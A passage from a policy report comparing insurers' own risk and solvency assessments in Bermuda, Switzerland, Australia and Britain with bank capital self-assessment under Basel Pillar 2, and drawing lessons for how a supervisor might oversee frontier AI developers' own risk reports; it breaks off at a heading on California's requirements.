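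Critics can answer that general wording makes adoption easy to claim. A country could satisfy 16.10 and 16.11 even if no independent person ever validated an ORSA and no insurer repeated one after a merger, because both steps are only guidance. General terms can also confuse the supervisors who apply them. In an earlier peer review of group supervision, most authorities found the definition of "insurance groups" challenging, according to CMS's *Report from expert review teams conducting the self-assessment and peer review*.

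The IAIS anticipated part of this criticism. Under its assessment method, legislation is not enough for full observance without matching supervisory practice. The rule is sound, but assessors can see only part of that practice through a questionnaire. The record is therefore stronger evidence against how the IAIS checks adoption than against its decision to write principles.

### What this implies for a global AI standard

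ICP 16 relies on supervisors who already license insurers and can demand their documents. A similar AI standard would achieve little in a country where no authority can require developers to submit risk reports. Such a country would first have to create a supervisor or give an existing agency that power.

Gaps in coverage would also matter more for AI. An insurer that avoids the ORSA mainly endangers its own policyholders, whereas a dangerous AI model could cause harm far from its developer's home country. An AI standard could therefore fail despite an excellent average score if the one country that ignored it was home to a frontier developer. But few countries host such developers, so adoption by those few would cover most of the risk. The insurance record is mildly encouraging, since 17 of the 20 authorities from FSB jurisdictions observed or largely observed ICP 16. However, those authorities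 had supervised insurers for years, and governments might have to restrain companies they see as a national advantage under an AI standard.

The drafters of an AI standard would also have to decide what to require and what to leave as guidance. If assessors grade only the requirements, the standard should require a new assessment after a major change in a model and a review by someone independent of the people who built it. The IAIS requires a periodic independent review for its largest groups, but covers event-triggered ORSAs only in guidance.

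## Four national versions: Bermuda, Switzerland, Australia and Britain

ICP 16 leaves each country to decide when an insurer files its assessment, who approves it, and what happens when the insurer's risks change. Bermuda, Switzerland, Australia and Britain have decided differently. All four expect an insurer to examine its risks and the capital it needs to cover them, so Saltmarsh Mutual could do much the same analysis in any of them. The differences would matter if it bought a rival in March, two months after finishing its assessment, or if its supervisor thought the assessment was poor.

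### Bermuda: a schedule in the capital return

Bermuda is one of the world's main reinsurance centres. Its supervisor, the Bermuda Monetary Authority (BMA), proposed the commercial insurer's solvency self-assessment (CISSA) two years before the NAIC adopted its Model Act. The BMA's *Consultation Paper on Commercial Insurer's Solvency Self Assessment* (2010) set out six principles. The first concerned the role of the board and senior management. Under the other five, the assessment should cover all material risks, determine the financial resources needed to manage the business, be forward-looking, pass a "use test" and leave an appropriate written record.

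A use test asks whether managers rely on the assessment when they make decisions. At Saltmarsh, a supervisor might look for evidence that the storm estimate led to the cap on houses insured in any one village. If Saltmarsh set the cap first and wrote the assessment afterwards to justify it, the company would fail the test, however good the document looked.

The Bermuda Monetary Authority (BMA) makes solvency rules for different classes of insurer under the Insurance Act 1978. Insurance groups have their own rules, dating from 2011, which the law firm Conyers reprints with the Act in *Insurance Act 1978 and Related Legislation for Commercial Insurers* (2024). Three classes of general insurer (3A, 3B and 4), three classes of long-term insurer (C, D and E) and all insurance groups must file a capital and solvency return every year, according to the BMA's *2024 Year End Insurance Group Instructions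 Handbook* (2024). General insurers sell products such as property and liability insurance, while long-term insurers mainly sell life insurance and annuities.

The CISSA is Schedule IX of this return, so it is due on the same date. Insurance groups file an equivalent assessment with their own returns. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *2024 Year end General Business Handbook* (2024) has about four pages of instructions for the CISSA and about fourteen for a separate schedule on risk management. The return also contains the information an insurer uses to calculate its Enhanced Capital Requirement, the capital it must hold given its risks, and its Target Capital Level, a higher figure that serves as an early warning.

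Because all this arrives together, the BMA can compare an insurer's own view of its risks with its regulatory figures. If Saltmarsh assumed a storm loss of €8 million in its CISSA but the return's catastrophe schedule showed €12 million, an analyst could spot the conflict without requesting another document. But filing everything together may also lead staff to treat the CISSA as one more schedule to fill in, the habit EIOPA warned EU insurers about.

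A weak CISSA probably does not raise an insurer's required capital automatically, because the rules prescribe how that capital is calculated. The BMA would have to decide on an increase as part of its supervision. It planned from the start to connect the CISSA to its supervisory review process, and the 2010 paper has a chapter on how they relate.

The Bermuda Monetary Authority (BMA) also reads the self-assessments together. For a report on liquidity risk, which updated a similar 2024 study, it used CISSA submissions from across the long-term sector, investment data and stress test results. This can reveal a danger that no single insurer could see. If twenty life insurers each plan to raise cash in a crisis by selling the same type of bond, each plan may look sound, but the insurers cannot all sell at a good price at once.

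### Switzerland: a report tied to the business plan

The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) sets out its expectations in *Circular 2016/3 ORSA* (2015). The circular expands on Article 96a of the Insurance Supervision Ordinance, which requires insurers to carry out an ORSA. FINMA last revised the circular in June 2024, effective 1 September that year. The revision removed thirteen paragraphs and added three, on exemptions, extra reports and small insurers.

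The duty applies to all Swiss insurers and reinsurers, Swiss branches of foreign insurers, and the groups that FINMA supervises. According to FINMA's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)*, they must assess themselves at least once a year. A group sends separate reports for its supervised insurers and one for the group as a whole.

Smaller insurers, those in supervisory categories 4 and 5, now have to report too, and their first reports were due by 31 January 2026. An insurer can apply for an exemption if it gives reasons, and FINMA can limit the exemption to the type, scope or frequency of reporting, or withdraw it later with reasonable notice. The exemption covers only the report, so an exempt Swiss Saltmarsh would still have to assess its risks, whereas an American Saltmarsh would not.

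#### Following a bad year into the next one

The Swiss assessment is built around scenarios that the insurer chooses to suit its own situation. Each scenario must cover the whole planning period, follow the chain of cause and effect, and account for how managers would respond. For every year of every scenario, the insurer must work out whether it has enough capital, both on the regulatory basis and on any other basis it uses to run the company.

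Suppose Saltmarsh plans three years ahead. In the first year, the severe storm reduces its capital to €8 million. In the second, its reinsurer raises prices sharply, and Saltmarsh responds by insuring a quarter fewer houses. If its capital requirement falls in proportion, from €12 million to €9 million, and it earns €1 million in profit, it will have exactly the capital it needs. A test that stopped after the first storm would not show that Saltmarsh recovered only by shrinking, or that it would start the third year with less income and no margin for another storm.

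The circular also requires insurers to list and analyse each material concentration of risk, whether in a place, a type of business or a single counterparty. They must check whether they have counted the same capital twice, and whether they could move capital to where they need it. Groups must consider which countries their cash and capital are in, because a surplus in one country may do little to help a struggling company in another.

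#### The January deadline

An insurer sends FINMA its report after completing its business plan, and no later than 31 January of the plan's first year. If Saltmarsh's plan runs from 2027 to 2029, its report is due by 31 January 2027. FINMA therefore receives the assessment near the start of the period it describes. The timing also encourages insurers to do the assessment while its results can still change the plan.

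The rules on events are looser. Under the circular, a significant change in an insurer's risks "may result in" a partial or full repeat of the ORSA, and FINMA may order a report if the insurer's risks or the intensity of supervision change. After buying its rival in March, Saltmarsh could redo only the parts of the assessment that the purchase affected. Its next report would be due the following January unless FINMA ordered one sooner. This spares insurers from reporting minor events, but FINMA would have to learn about the purchase some other way before it could order a report.

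The board and executives must take ORSA results into account in their decisions and regularly consider whether the process is useful for running the company. Insurers must bring the ORSA within their internal controls and document the most important of those controls, but the circular does not require an independent review or the board's signature on the report. Insurers must also assess in the report how effective the ORSA is as a management tool. A company whose managers ignore the ORSA has little reason to admit it, so this assessment is weak evidence unless FINMA checks it against actual decisions.

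FINMA systematically checks each year whether insurers have complied. The circular does not provide for extra capital when an assessment is poor, so FINMA would have to rely on other powers under Swiss law.

### Australia: the bank process for insurers

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises both banks and insurers, and it calls the self-assessment for both an Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP). It has required general insurers, life insurers, friendly societies and insurance groups to have an ICAAP since 1 January 2013, according to its *Letter to general insurers and life companies* (2014). A single guide, APRA's *CPG 110 Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process and Supervisory Review* (2024), now covers several industries.

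APRA's *GPS 110 Capital Adequacy* (2023) imposes this duty on general insurers and their groups. It has been binding since 1 July 2023, when private health insurers also came under similar rules. The larger health insurers had to submit their first summary statement immediately, while smaller ones generally had until 1 July 2025, according to Bright Law's *New Private Health Insurance capital framework review*.

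The ICAAP is a continuing process for managing capital that includes assessments, whereas an ORSA is itself an assessment. APRA's *Insurance (prudential standard) determination* (2023) requires an insurer, as part of its ICAAP, to monitor whether it meets its legal requirements and its own capital targets, run stress tests, report the outcomes to its board and senior management, and make sure business decisions take the ICAAP into account.

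#### A standing statement and an annual report

The insurer writes two documents. The ICAAP summary statement stays in place from year to year and describes at a high level how the insurer assesses and manages its capital. The ICAAP report is annual.

Suppose Saltmarsh's summary statement sets a capital target of €16 million. If capital falls below €15 million, managers must buy more reinsurance and stop selling new policies in the most exposed villages. In August, a hailstorm reduces capital to €14.5 million. When the annual report arrives, APRA can check whether managers did what the company had committed to do, without having to answer the much harder question of whether €15 million was the right level.

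This works only if the summary statement is reasonably complete. In 2013, the first year of the rules, APRA comprehensively reviewed the statements and looked at how far each one could be understood on its own. It told the industry that insurers typically kept some of the supporting information in other documents, such as their risk appetite statements and business plans. Some insurers said they would put further detail, for example on stress testing, in the annual report instead. Leaving information out of the statement makes the comparison harder. If Saltmarsh first explained its response to a hailstorm in the report written afterwards, APRA would have no earlier commitment to check it against.

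The same feedback included questions for boards about whether they had determined how business decisions affected the company's risk appetite and available capital, how to monitor those effects, and how to use what they learned. These questions are closer to Bermuda's use test than to the US attestation.

#### Triggers inside the company

The "triggers" in an Australian ICAAP are levels that warn managers of a possible breach of the capital requirements, with specified actions to prevent or correct it. They are not events that require a new assessment. Saltmarsh's €15 million level is one such trigger. Buying a rival would set it off only if the purchase used up enough capital.

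GPS 110 partly makes up for this by requiring insurers to inform APRA of planned or unplanned changes to their capital adequacy, or to seek its approval. If Saltmarsh planned to pay for the purchase out of capital, APRA might therefore hear about it beforehand. Neither rule is well suited to a change that makes a company riskier without immediately changing its capital, such as Saltmarsh moving all its claims onto new software.

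Australia links self-assessment to required capital more directly than the other three. APRA's guide to preparing an ICAAP also explains how APRA can adjust the capital an institution must hold after a supervisory review. This gives an insurer good reason to take the review seriously, but also a reason to make its risks look smaller, as the German banks did when their estimates set their capital requirements. The incentive is probably weaker in Australia, because an insurer's estimate changes the requirement only if APRA decides that it should.

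### Britain: what survived Brexit

Britain's insurance supervisor is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England. EU law applied in Britain until the end of 2020, and the government then kept most of the insurance rules in domestic law. The PRA later moved the remaining rules for firms into its own rulebook, with effect from 31 December 2024. It could have redesigned the ORSA at that point, but it kept nearly all of it unchanged.

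The PRA rulebook requires the same three assessments as Article 45 of Solvency II, and still cites the EU article each rule came from. The ORSA must also be part of the insurer's business strategy. Insurers that use certain adjustments must check whether they meet their capital requirements with and without them, which shows how much their compliance depends on the adjustments. One of these, the matching adjustment, reduces the reported value of long-term liabilities when an insurer holds suitable assets to match them.

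The rulebook also requires the report to give the insurer's results and conclusions, its methods and main assumptions, and a comparison of three amounts. For Saltmarsh these would be the €24 million it needs by its own assessment, the €12 million the law requires and the €20 million it has. The report must also describe any measurable risks that the standard calculation leaves out, and quantify them if the difference is significant. Saltmarsh would need to quantify the risk from its concentration on one coast.

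#### Timing

British insurers must perform an ORSA "regularly and without delay following any significant change" in their risks. The rule does not define "regularly", but the PRA expects firms to follow the EU's ORSA guidelines proportionately, as they stood at the end of 2020. Those guidelines set a minimum of one assessment a year. The PRA repeats this expectation in an updated statement on the guidelines, *Solvency II* (2026), which takes effect on 31 December 2026. The annual assessment will therefore remain a supervisory expectation in Britain when the EU makes it a legal requirement in January 2027.

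Under the PRA reporting rules, insurers must send the ORSA report within 10 business days of concluding the assessment. The inherited EU regulation, in *Article 312 Deadlines*, allowed two weeks, so the change matters only when there is a public holiday. The deadline guarantees that the PRA gets a fresh report, but a slow insurer can still delay the report by finishing the assessment late, which Switzerland's fixed date does not allow.

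The PRA also considers it good practice for each insurer to define in advance what would trigger an extra ORSA. These triggers go into a separate ORSA policy, which the board should approve at least annually. Saltmarsh's policy might list any acquisition that increases the number of houses it insures by more than a tenth. After buying its rival in March, it would have to repeat the assessment without delay and send the PRA the new report within 10 business days of finishing it. Of the four regimes, Britain's gives the supervisor the firmest assurance of receiving a new report after such a purchase.

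#### The board and the auditors

In its guidance on the ORSA, the PRA expects the report to show that the board signed it off, and to include the main conclusions and the actions managers agreed to take. Insurers should also keep evidence of the discussion behind the decision, such as a log of decisions and a list of follow-up actions assigned to named people. If the insurer accepts a material risk, the report should explain why. The PRA adds that good reports often have a clear summary and "are not too long".

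Britain does not require an outside expert to review each ORSA, but every insurer must have an internal audit function that is independent of its operations and reports to the board at least once a year. Auditors must evaluate the insurer's system of governance, which includes risk management and therefore the ORSA. The insurer's actuaries must also contribute to the risk modelling behind the ORSA. These rules provide some independent checking inside the company, though an auditor could approve the process without re-estimating risks such as storm losses.

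#### What the PRA cut, and why it kept the ORSA

The largest cut to a related requirement was the Regular Supervisory Report, a separate document that insurers sent to the PRA every three years, with a summary of material changes each year in between. The PRA stopped collecting both from the end of 2023. It said in *Regular supervisory report* (2024) that a report every three years would not provide timely information, and that other changes to reporting had made it less relevant. Nineteen respondents supported the decision, and one warned that it would leave a gap.

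The PRA also removed a net 107 reporting templates, a third of the total, according to its *Review of Solvency II reporting and disclosure phase 2 near final* (2024). That count treats annual, quarterly, individual and group versions as separate templates, so a typical insurer's work did not necessarily fall by a third. Several respondents expected little overall saving because new and rearranged templates would offset the cuts.

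The PRA kept the ORSA requirement for British branches of foreign insurers. One respondent had argued that branches should not have to send the information again, because the PRA could get it from the insurer's home supervisor. The PRA replied in May 2026 that keeping the requirement was proportionate because it had already abolished the Regular Supervisory Report, which made the ORSA a more important source of information.

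The PRA made the branch requirement easier to meet in a second statement with the same main title, *Solvency II* (2026). From 31 December 2026, a foreign insurer may be able to submit its company-wide ORSA, usually with an annex covering the branch's business, its material risks and anything else agreed with the branch's supervisor. A branch that writes its own ORSA must also summarise the whole company's solvency and show that the branch's management board signed off the report. These expectations do not apply to Swiss general insurers, which operate in Britain under a treaty.

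A further round of reporting changes followed in July 2026. The summary of changes in PRA's *PS18/26* (2026) includes none to the ORSA.

The PRA's choices make sense because an insurer's managers can use an ORSA, whereas they wrote the Regular Supervisory Report mainly for the supervisor. If one had to go, it was better to keep the ORSA, which might improve the company's own decisions. But the PRA now depends more on a document whose scenarios and methods the insurer chooses, and has fewer other reports to check it against.

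The PRA reviews ORSAs "on a risk-based and proportionate basis", so a small, simple insurer can expect less attention than a large one. It can also impose capital add-ons. Its 2024 reforms introduced one for limitations in an insurer's own capital model, according to Hymans Robertson's *Newsflash PRA Policy Statement 2 24 on Solvency UK Reform* (2024). An insurer that uses such a model must show in its ORSA that the model is still adequate. The ORSA does not set the capital requirement, but a poor explanation in it could lead the PRA to examine the model more closely.

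### The four regimes compared

| | Bermuda | Switzerland | Australia | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Name** | CISSA, with a group counterpart | ORSA | ICAAP | ORSA |
| **Main legal basis** | Insurance Act 1978 and solvency rules | Article 96a of the Insurance Supervision Ordinance | APRA prudential standards, such as GPS 110 | PRA Rulebook |
| **Who must do it** | Six classes of commercial insurer, and groups | All insurers, foreign branches and supervised groups; exemptions from reporting on application | General, life and private health insurers, friendly societies and groups | Insurers under the Solvency II rules, Lloyd's and most foreign branches |
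| **What the supervisor receives** | A schedule in the annual capital return | A separate annual report | A standing summary statement and an annual report | A report on every ORSA |
| **When it is due** | On the filing date of the capital return | By 31 January of the first planning year | Annually, for the report | Within 10 business days of concluding the ORSA |
| **After a change in the firm** | The BMA can compare the next return with the last | The insurer may repeat all or part of the ORSA; FINMA may order a report | The insurer informs APRA, or seeks approval, if capital adequacy changes | The insurer must repeat the ORSA without delay |
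| **Role of the board** | First of the six principles proposed in 2010 | Uses the results in its decisions | Receives reports on the ICAAP and its outcomes | Signs off the report and approves the ORSA policy each year |
| **What the supervisor does with it** | Supervisory review and studies of the whole sector | Annual review of compliance | Supervisory review that can adjust required capital | Risk-based review, with capital add-ons available under other rules |

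Much of this variation is administrative. Saltmarsh could turn a Swiss report into a British one in a few weeks, because the two supervisors want similar scenarios and comparisons of capital. Changing the filing date by a month or two would not affect the accuracy of its storm estimate. The treatment of change matters more. Britain obliges the insurer to act, Switzerland leaves more to the judgement of the insurer and FINMA, and Australia monitors the level of capital. The consequences of a poor assessment also differ, since Australia's review of the ICAAP can lead to higher required capital, while the Swiss circular provides for no such increase. Britain and Switzerland require insurers to keep a written policy on how they conduct the ORSA, but their reporting rules require only the report itself. APRA also receives the summary statement, which describes how the insurer manages its capital.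 APRA can then check whether the insurer does what it said it would, even when nobody can tell whether its estimates are right.

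## The bank version: ICAAP under Basel Pillar 2

The ICAAP that Australian insurers perform began as a rule for banks. In Europe, a bank that falls below the capital requirement set after its review may, in the worst case, lose its licence.

The Basel Committee introduced the idea in its second accord, in 2004. Pillar 1 sets minimum capital by formula, mainly for the risks that borrowers default, market prices fall or operations fail. Pillar 2 deals with what the formulas miss, such as a sudden change in interest rates or weak internal controls. Pillar 3 requires banks to publish information so that investors can judge them too.

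### The four principles

*The evolution of the Pillar 2 framework for banks* (Bevilacqua, Cannata and colleagues, 2019), a paper for the Bank of Italy, describes the four principles on which Pillar 2 rests. The first, the only one addressed to banks, requires a bank to assess how much capital it needs for its risks and to show that its internal targets are well founded and fit its circumstances. The assessment should include rigorous stress tests run by the bank itself. The Basel text did not mention tests run by supervisors here.

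Under the second principle, supervisors should regularly review the bank's assessment. They can inspect the bank, study its documents off site, question its managers and use its external auditors' work. Under the third, supervisors should expect banks to hold more capital than the Pillar 1 minimum and should have the power to require it. Under the fourth, they should intervene before a bank's capital falls below the minimum, for example by restricting dividends or ordering the bank to raise capital.

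The Basel text presented capital as only one way to address a bank's problems. A bank with poor controls needs better ones, but these may take years to build. Requiring extra capital in the meantime could give the bank a reason to hurry, and the supervisor could remove the requirement once the improvements worked.

### How EU law made the add-on binding

The EU put Pillar 2 into law in 2006 and divided it into the bank's own assessment, called the ICAAP, and the supervisor's evaluation of the bank, called the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP). Most countries were still putting the new rules into practice when the 2008 financial crisis began.

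Basel had treated capital above the minimum as a supervisory expectation, often a target ratio. A 2013 EU directive and the European Banking Authority's accompanying guidelines turned this extra capital into a requirement that a bank must meet at all times. A bank that breaches it can lose its authorisation, and the breach is one ground on which authorities can declare the bank failing or likely to fail. Supervisors can also give "Pillar 2 guidance", a further amount that they expect a bank to hold in case of a severe downturn. The guidance is not legally binding.

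### From the bank's estimate to a requirement

Eastmoor Bank, an invented lender, has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. A €200,000 mortgage with a risk weight of 35% adds €70,000 to the total, while a company loan of the same size with a weight of 100% adds the full €200,000. Pillar 1 requires capital of 8% of this total, so Eastmoor needs €8 billion before anyone considers its particular risks.

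In its ICAAP, Eastmoor estimates the extra capital it needs for each risk separately. Its estimates are €500 million for a sharp rise in interest rates, €400 million for its heavy lending on property in one region, and €100 million for a shortfall in its staff pension scheme, which add up to €1 billion.

Under the European guidelines, the supervisor starts from these figures and compares each with a benchmark. Suppose the benchmarks are €700 million for interest rates and €900 million for property. In discussions with the supervisor, Eastmoor produces records showing that its depositors move their money more slowly than assumed in the benchmark, and the supervisor settles on €600 million for interest rates. The bank has no comparable evidence about property, so the supervisor uses €900 million. It accepts the pension estimate. If the supervisor had thought Eastmoor's figures were generally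 unreliable, it would have relied more on the benchmarks, as the guidelines direct.

Supervisors may also add capital for models that understate risk and for weak governance. Eastmoor's loan officers often ignore their lending limits, so the supervisor adds €400 million until the bank fixes the problem. The add-on is now €2 billion, or 2% of risk-weighted assets, twice what Eastmoor proposed.

The kind of capital matters as well as the amount. At least 56.25% of the add-on, or €1.125 billion for Eastmoor, must normally be Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), the highest-quality capital, which consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits. At least 75%, or €1.5 billion, must be Tier 1 capital, which includes CET1 and certain bonds that can absorb losses while the bank is still operating. The remaining €500 million can be of lower quality. Before 2021, euro area supervisors required the whole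 add-on to be CET1.

The add-on sits between the Pillar 1 minimum and several buffers. The table shows Eastmoor's position with only the most common of these buffers, and assumes guidance of 1%.

| Layer | Share of risk-weighted assets | Amount | If the bank falls short |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Pillar 1 minimum | 8% | €8 billion | Breach of a binding requirement |
| Pillar 2 add-on | 2% | €2 billion | Breach of a binding requirement |
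| Capital conservation buffer | 2.5% | €2.5 billion | Automatic limits on dividends and bonuses |
| Pillar 2 guidance | 1% | €1 billion | No legal breach, but closer attention from the supervisor |

If Eastmoor holds €13.5 billion and loses €2 billion, it must limit its dividends. If it loses €4 billion instead, it has €9.5 billion left and is breaking the law, although it still has more than the Pillar 1 minimum. Under the Basel text alone, it would only have missed a target.

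### The euro area: scores and a new method

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Its teams assess each bank's business model, governance, and risks to capital and liquidity, and give scores from 1 to 4, where 4 is the worst. According to a text published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), they first collect data from the bank's reports. A program then generates a score for the level of risk, which supervisors can adjust within a set range. This lets them account for things that ratios do not capture, such as an overbearing chief executive, but it also leads to some inconsistency between teams.

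The ECB has now changed how it turns scores into add-ons. Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, explains the old method in *Reviewing the Pillar 2 requirement methodology* (2025). Supervisors used to begin with the bank's overall score, which gave a first figure for the whole add-on. They divided that figure among the bank's risks using information from its ICAAP, checked the parts against similar banks and their own judgement, and added them up again.

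The new method starts from the separate risks. *Reforming add-ons*, by KPMG, a consultancy that advises banks, says each score has a range of possible add-ons. For a score of 2 on one element, supervisors can choose an add-on between 0.10% and 0.25% of risk-weighted assets, which at Eastmoor would be €100 million to €250 million. They sum the add-ons and can then adjust the total within limits. The ECB used this method in its 2026 reviews, and the resulting requirements apply from 1 January 2027.

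Under the new method, the figures in a bank's ICAAP no longer directly affect its add-on. The quality of the ICAAP still influences the bank's scores for governance, business model and risk management. If Eastmoor cut its property estimate from €400 million to €200 million, the change would not directly lower its add-on. If supervisors found the new estimate careless, a worse governance score could raise Eastmoor's requirement.

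This nearly reverses the ECB's approach in 2019, when it was working to give banks' own estimates more weight. Bevilacqua and colleagues thought improving those estimates was the only feasible course, because simple supervisory models could not capture the risks of a complex bank. Buch justifies the change as a simplification that makes the link between a weakness and its consequences clearer to banks, and does not mention distrust of their figures. Still, a bank now has less to gain from skewing an estimate in its favour.

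The numbers have changed little so far. According to the ECB, the average add-on for 2026 was about 2.1% of risk-weighted assets, and the average overall score was 2.5, slightly better than the year before. The ECB (2025) put the CET1 part of the add-on at 1.2% and lowered its non-binding guidance from 1.3% to 1.1%. In November 2026, the ECB (2026) announced that requirements for 2027, the first under the new method, would again be broadly stable. ING, a large Dutch bank, kept its add-on of 1.70%.

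KPMG counted only 12 cases since 2020 in which a bank's add-on changed by half a percentage point or more from one year to the next. Banks' risks may be that steady, but supervisors also seem to smooth the results. In an ECB working paper, Bobeică and Oprică found that supervisors reweight the components of the overall score to reflect qualitative information, which evens out fluctuations.

The ECB can still use an add-on to signal concern about a specific risk. ABN AMRO, another Dutch bank, saw its add-on for 2026 rise from 2.25% to 2.60%, mainly because of its interest-only mortgages, on which borrowers repay the loan itself only at the end. How much pressure an add-on puts on a bank depends on how much capital the bank has to spare. La Banque Postale in France has an add-on of 2.25% for 2027 and a total requirement of 13.986%, according to 24matins' *Notification SREP 2026* (2026), which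 carries the bank's own announcement. It held 21.2% in June 2026, so the ECB could double the add-on and the bank would still have enough capital.

### Britain: asking for an independent view

Britain has a similar structure under different names. Pillar 2A is the binding add-on, and the PRA buffer is capital a bank should be able to use up in a severe downturn without breaching its requirements. The PRA sets Pillar 2A using its own methods and the bank's ICAAP calculations, then compares its decisions across similar banks. Britain therefore still gives the bank's figures a direct role, which the ECB no longer does.

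This makes it important that the figures are the bank's own. In *The Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP)* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, the PRA warns that a bank "merely attempting to replicate the PRA's own methodologies" is not carrying out its own assessment. The warning is sensible but hard to follow, because a bank that knows how the PRA will calculate the add-on has an obvious reason to calculate it the same way. The board must approve the ICAAP, and the bank must update it every year, or sooner if a change in its business suggests that it needs more capital.

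From the same date, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) will stop using one set of benchmarks, which compares banks that follow the standard formula for loan losses with banks that use their own models. In the PRA's *Pillar 2A review* (2026), eight respondents opposed the change, saying the benchmarks helped with their own assessments, and four supported it. The PRA thinks new Basel rules will make the standard formula more accurate and the comparison less useful.

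Two formula-based add-ons will replace the benchmarks. One covers lending to foreign governments and local authorities, and the other covers retail credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time, such as the unused part of a credit card limit. For similar credit lines, the PRA found that banks using their own models had capital requirements 23% higher on average than banks using the standard formula. A bank with robust evidence can use a figure below the PRA's reference point, but not below the Pillar 1 treatment.

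One respondent feared that formulas of this kind would undermine self-assessment. The concern has some merit, because a charge that applies to every bank with the same type of loan looks much like Pillar 1, and Bevilacqua and colleagues had warned against letting Pillar 2 turn into a second Pillar 1. But the PRA chose Pillar 2 so that banks could argue for a different figure. It had also proposed that banks use credit scenarios to assess unusual lending, such as loans to niche markets, but after the consultation it let them choose their own method. If a bank models these loans itself but doesn't explain the model in enough detail, the PRA may substitute conservative assumptions. The PRA will consult on further Pillar 2A methods in 2027.

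### The United States: the supervisor's stress test

In the United States, the Federal Reserve's stress tests took over much of the role that Basel gave to the bank's own assessment. In the system Bevilacqua and colleagues described in 2019, the Federal Reserve tested banks with more than $100 billion in assets against its own severe scenarios. Each bank's capital had to stay above the minimum after its planned dividends and share buybacks. The Federal Reserve also judged how well banks planned their capital. A bank with inadequate results had to submit a new capital plan, perhaps with a smaller dividend, but faced no explicit Pillar 2 add-on.

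In 2020 the Federal Reserve turned the test result into a continuing requirement, the stress capital buffer, which replaced a flat buffer of 2.5%. The new buffer equals the fall in a bank's capital ratio under the severe scenario plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. If the ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the test and planned dividends come to 0.5%, the buffer is 3.5%. A bank that uses part of its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

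A bank has little room to lower its buffer by assessing itself generously under this design, because the Federal Reserve chooses the scenario and makes the projection. But the bank can complain that the projection is wrong and that it cannot see why. In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging two years of results, so that buffers would change less from year to year, and publishing its models and scenarios for comment. Publication would force the Federal Reserve to defend its own figures, as European supervisors expect banks to do. It would also let banks choose assets that do well in a known test, whether or not those assets are safe.

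### Should the assessment lead to a binding number?

The main argument for a binding number is that it gives the supervisor leverage over the bank. The add-on is an option between persuasion and much heavier powers, and a US insurance commissioner has no such option when an ORSA report lacks substance. Eastmoor must hold €400 million of extra capital until its loan officers respect their limits, and its directors will notice that more than a critical letter. The bank also has to support its estimates with evidence, because the supervisor may replace a weak estimate with a higher one.

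But a bank that knows the number will be binding has a reason to start from the requirement it wants and work backwards. The PRA once openly gave British banks room to do this. In *The Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP)* (2020), a superseded edition of its guidance, it expected banks to "suggest a Pillar 2A capital amount" for trading positions that would be hard to sell. A bank had to support its suggestion with stressed losses, but it chose many of the assumptions. The bias that Behn and colleagues found in German banks' models suggests that banks are tempted to work backwards in this way.

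A binding number can also make banks less willing to argue. KPMG's consultants say that supervisors are more sympathetic to banks that use criticism to improve than to those that aggressively contest it, and that a bad impression is more likely to raise an add-on than a good one is to lower it. KPMG sells advice on managing supervisors, so it has an interest in saying that relationships matter. But if it is right, a bank with a sound objection might keep quiet.

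Finally, capital can distract from the actual weakness. Bevilacqua and colleagues write that capital does not repair bad governance or a bad business model, and they would use a capital add-on for such faults only as a last resort and for a limited time. The ECB seems to be moving in this direction. Koranyi reports in *ECB to make bank health checks shorter, more intrusive, Buch says* that it plans to make wider use of financial penalties and of legally binding orders to fix particular problems.

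The ECB's new method addresses the strongest of these objections fairly well. It keeps a legally binding capital requirement but bases it on the supervisor's scores, so a bank gains more from a careful assessment than from a low estimate. A bank can still make itself look better than it is, since it supplies much of the data behind the scores, and a polished ICAAP may earn a better governance score than it deserves. The method also makes more work for supervisors, who can no longer start from the bank's own calculation and correct it.

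### What could replace an add-on for AI

A capital add-on absorbs losses and makes a weakness expensive until the firm fixes it. Without a measure like capital, a supervisor of frontier AI developers could copy only the second function, and bank supervisors already have several other ways to do that. EU law lets bank supervisors limit activities that pose excessive risk. In Britain, when a bank manages interest rate risk badly, the Prudential Regulation Authority may tell it to reduce the exposure, constrain the assumptions in its models or correct its risk management, as well as to hold more capital.

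Limits on how a developer uses a model are probably the closest substitute. Suppose a developer's risk report concludes that a new model would give little help to someone making a biological weapon, but the supervisor finds that the testers gave up after a few simple attempts. The supervisor could restrict the model to vetted customers until the developer repeats the tests properly. Like Eastmoor's €400 million, the restriction would cost money every month and end when the developer fixed the problem. It would not cover internal use, so the supervisor would need other limits there, such as a cap on how many copies of the model may work without human review.

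A supervisor could also require a margin of safety in the safeguards themselves. If the evidence is limited, the developer would have to protect the model as though it were one level more dangerous than its tests indicate. The PRA does something similar when it substitutes conservative assumptions for a model that a bank has not explained. This approach would reward developers for disclosing more and could be applied in steps. But it needs an agreed scale of danger with matching safeguards, and the supervisor would have to check that the stronger safeguards worked.

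Money could play a smaller part. A developer might have to buy insurance or place a deposit, refundable once it corrects a fault. Either would get its executives' attention, but the supervisor would have little basis for choosing the amount, and a rich company might simply pay.

All of these substitutes share the add-on's difficulty to a greater degree, because a developer whose release date depends on its own test results would have far more at stake than a bank that could save some capital with a lower estimate. The ECB's answer, to base the consequence on the quality of the assessment instead of its figure, would help only in part. An honest and thorough report may find that a model is very dangerous, and the supervisor would then have to restrict the model because of that finding. The supervisor would therefore need its own evidence to compare with the developer's, as bank supervisors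 have benchmarks. Bank benchmarks draw on data from many similar firms, but there are few frontier developers, so an AI supervisor would probably have to run or commission tests itself.

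## What frontier AI developers already have to assess and report

Three US states and the European Union require frontier AI developers to report on their own risks. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois's audit requirement starts a year later. The EU's rules work partly through a voluntary code of practice. Some developers also publish longer risk assessments on terms they set themselves.

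### California's three documents

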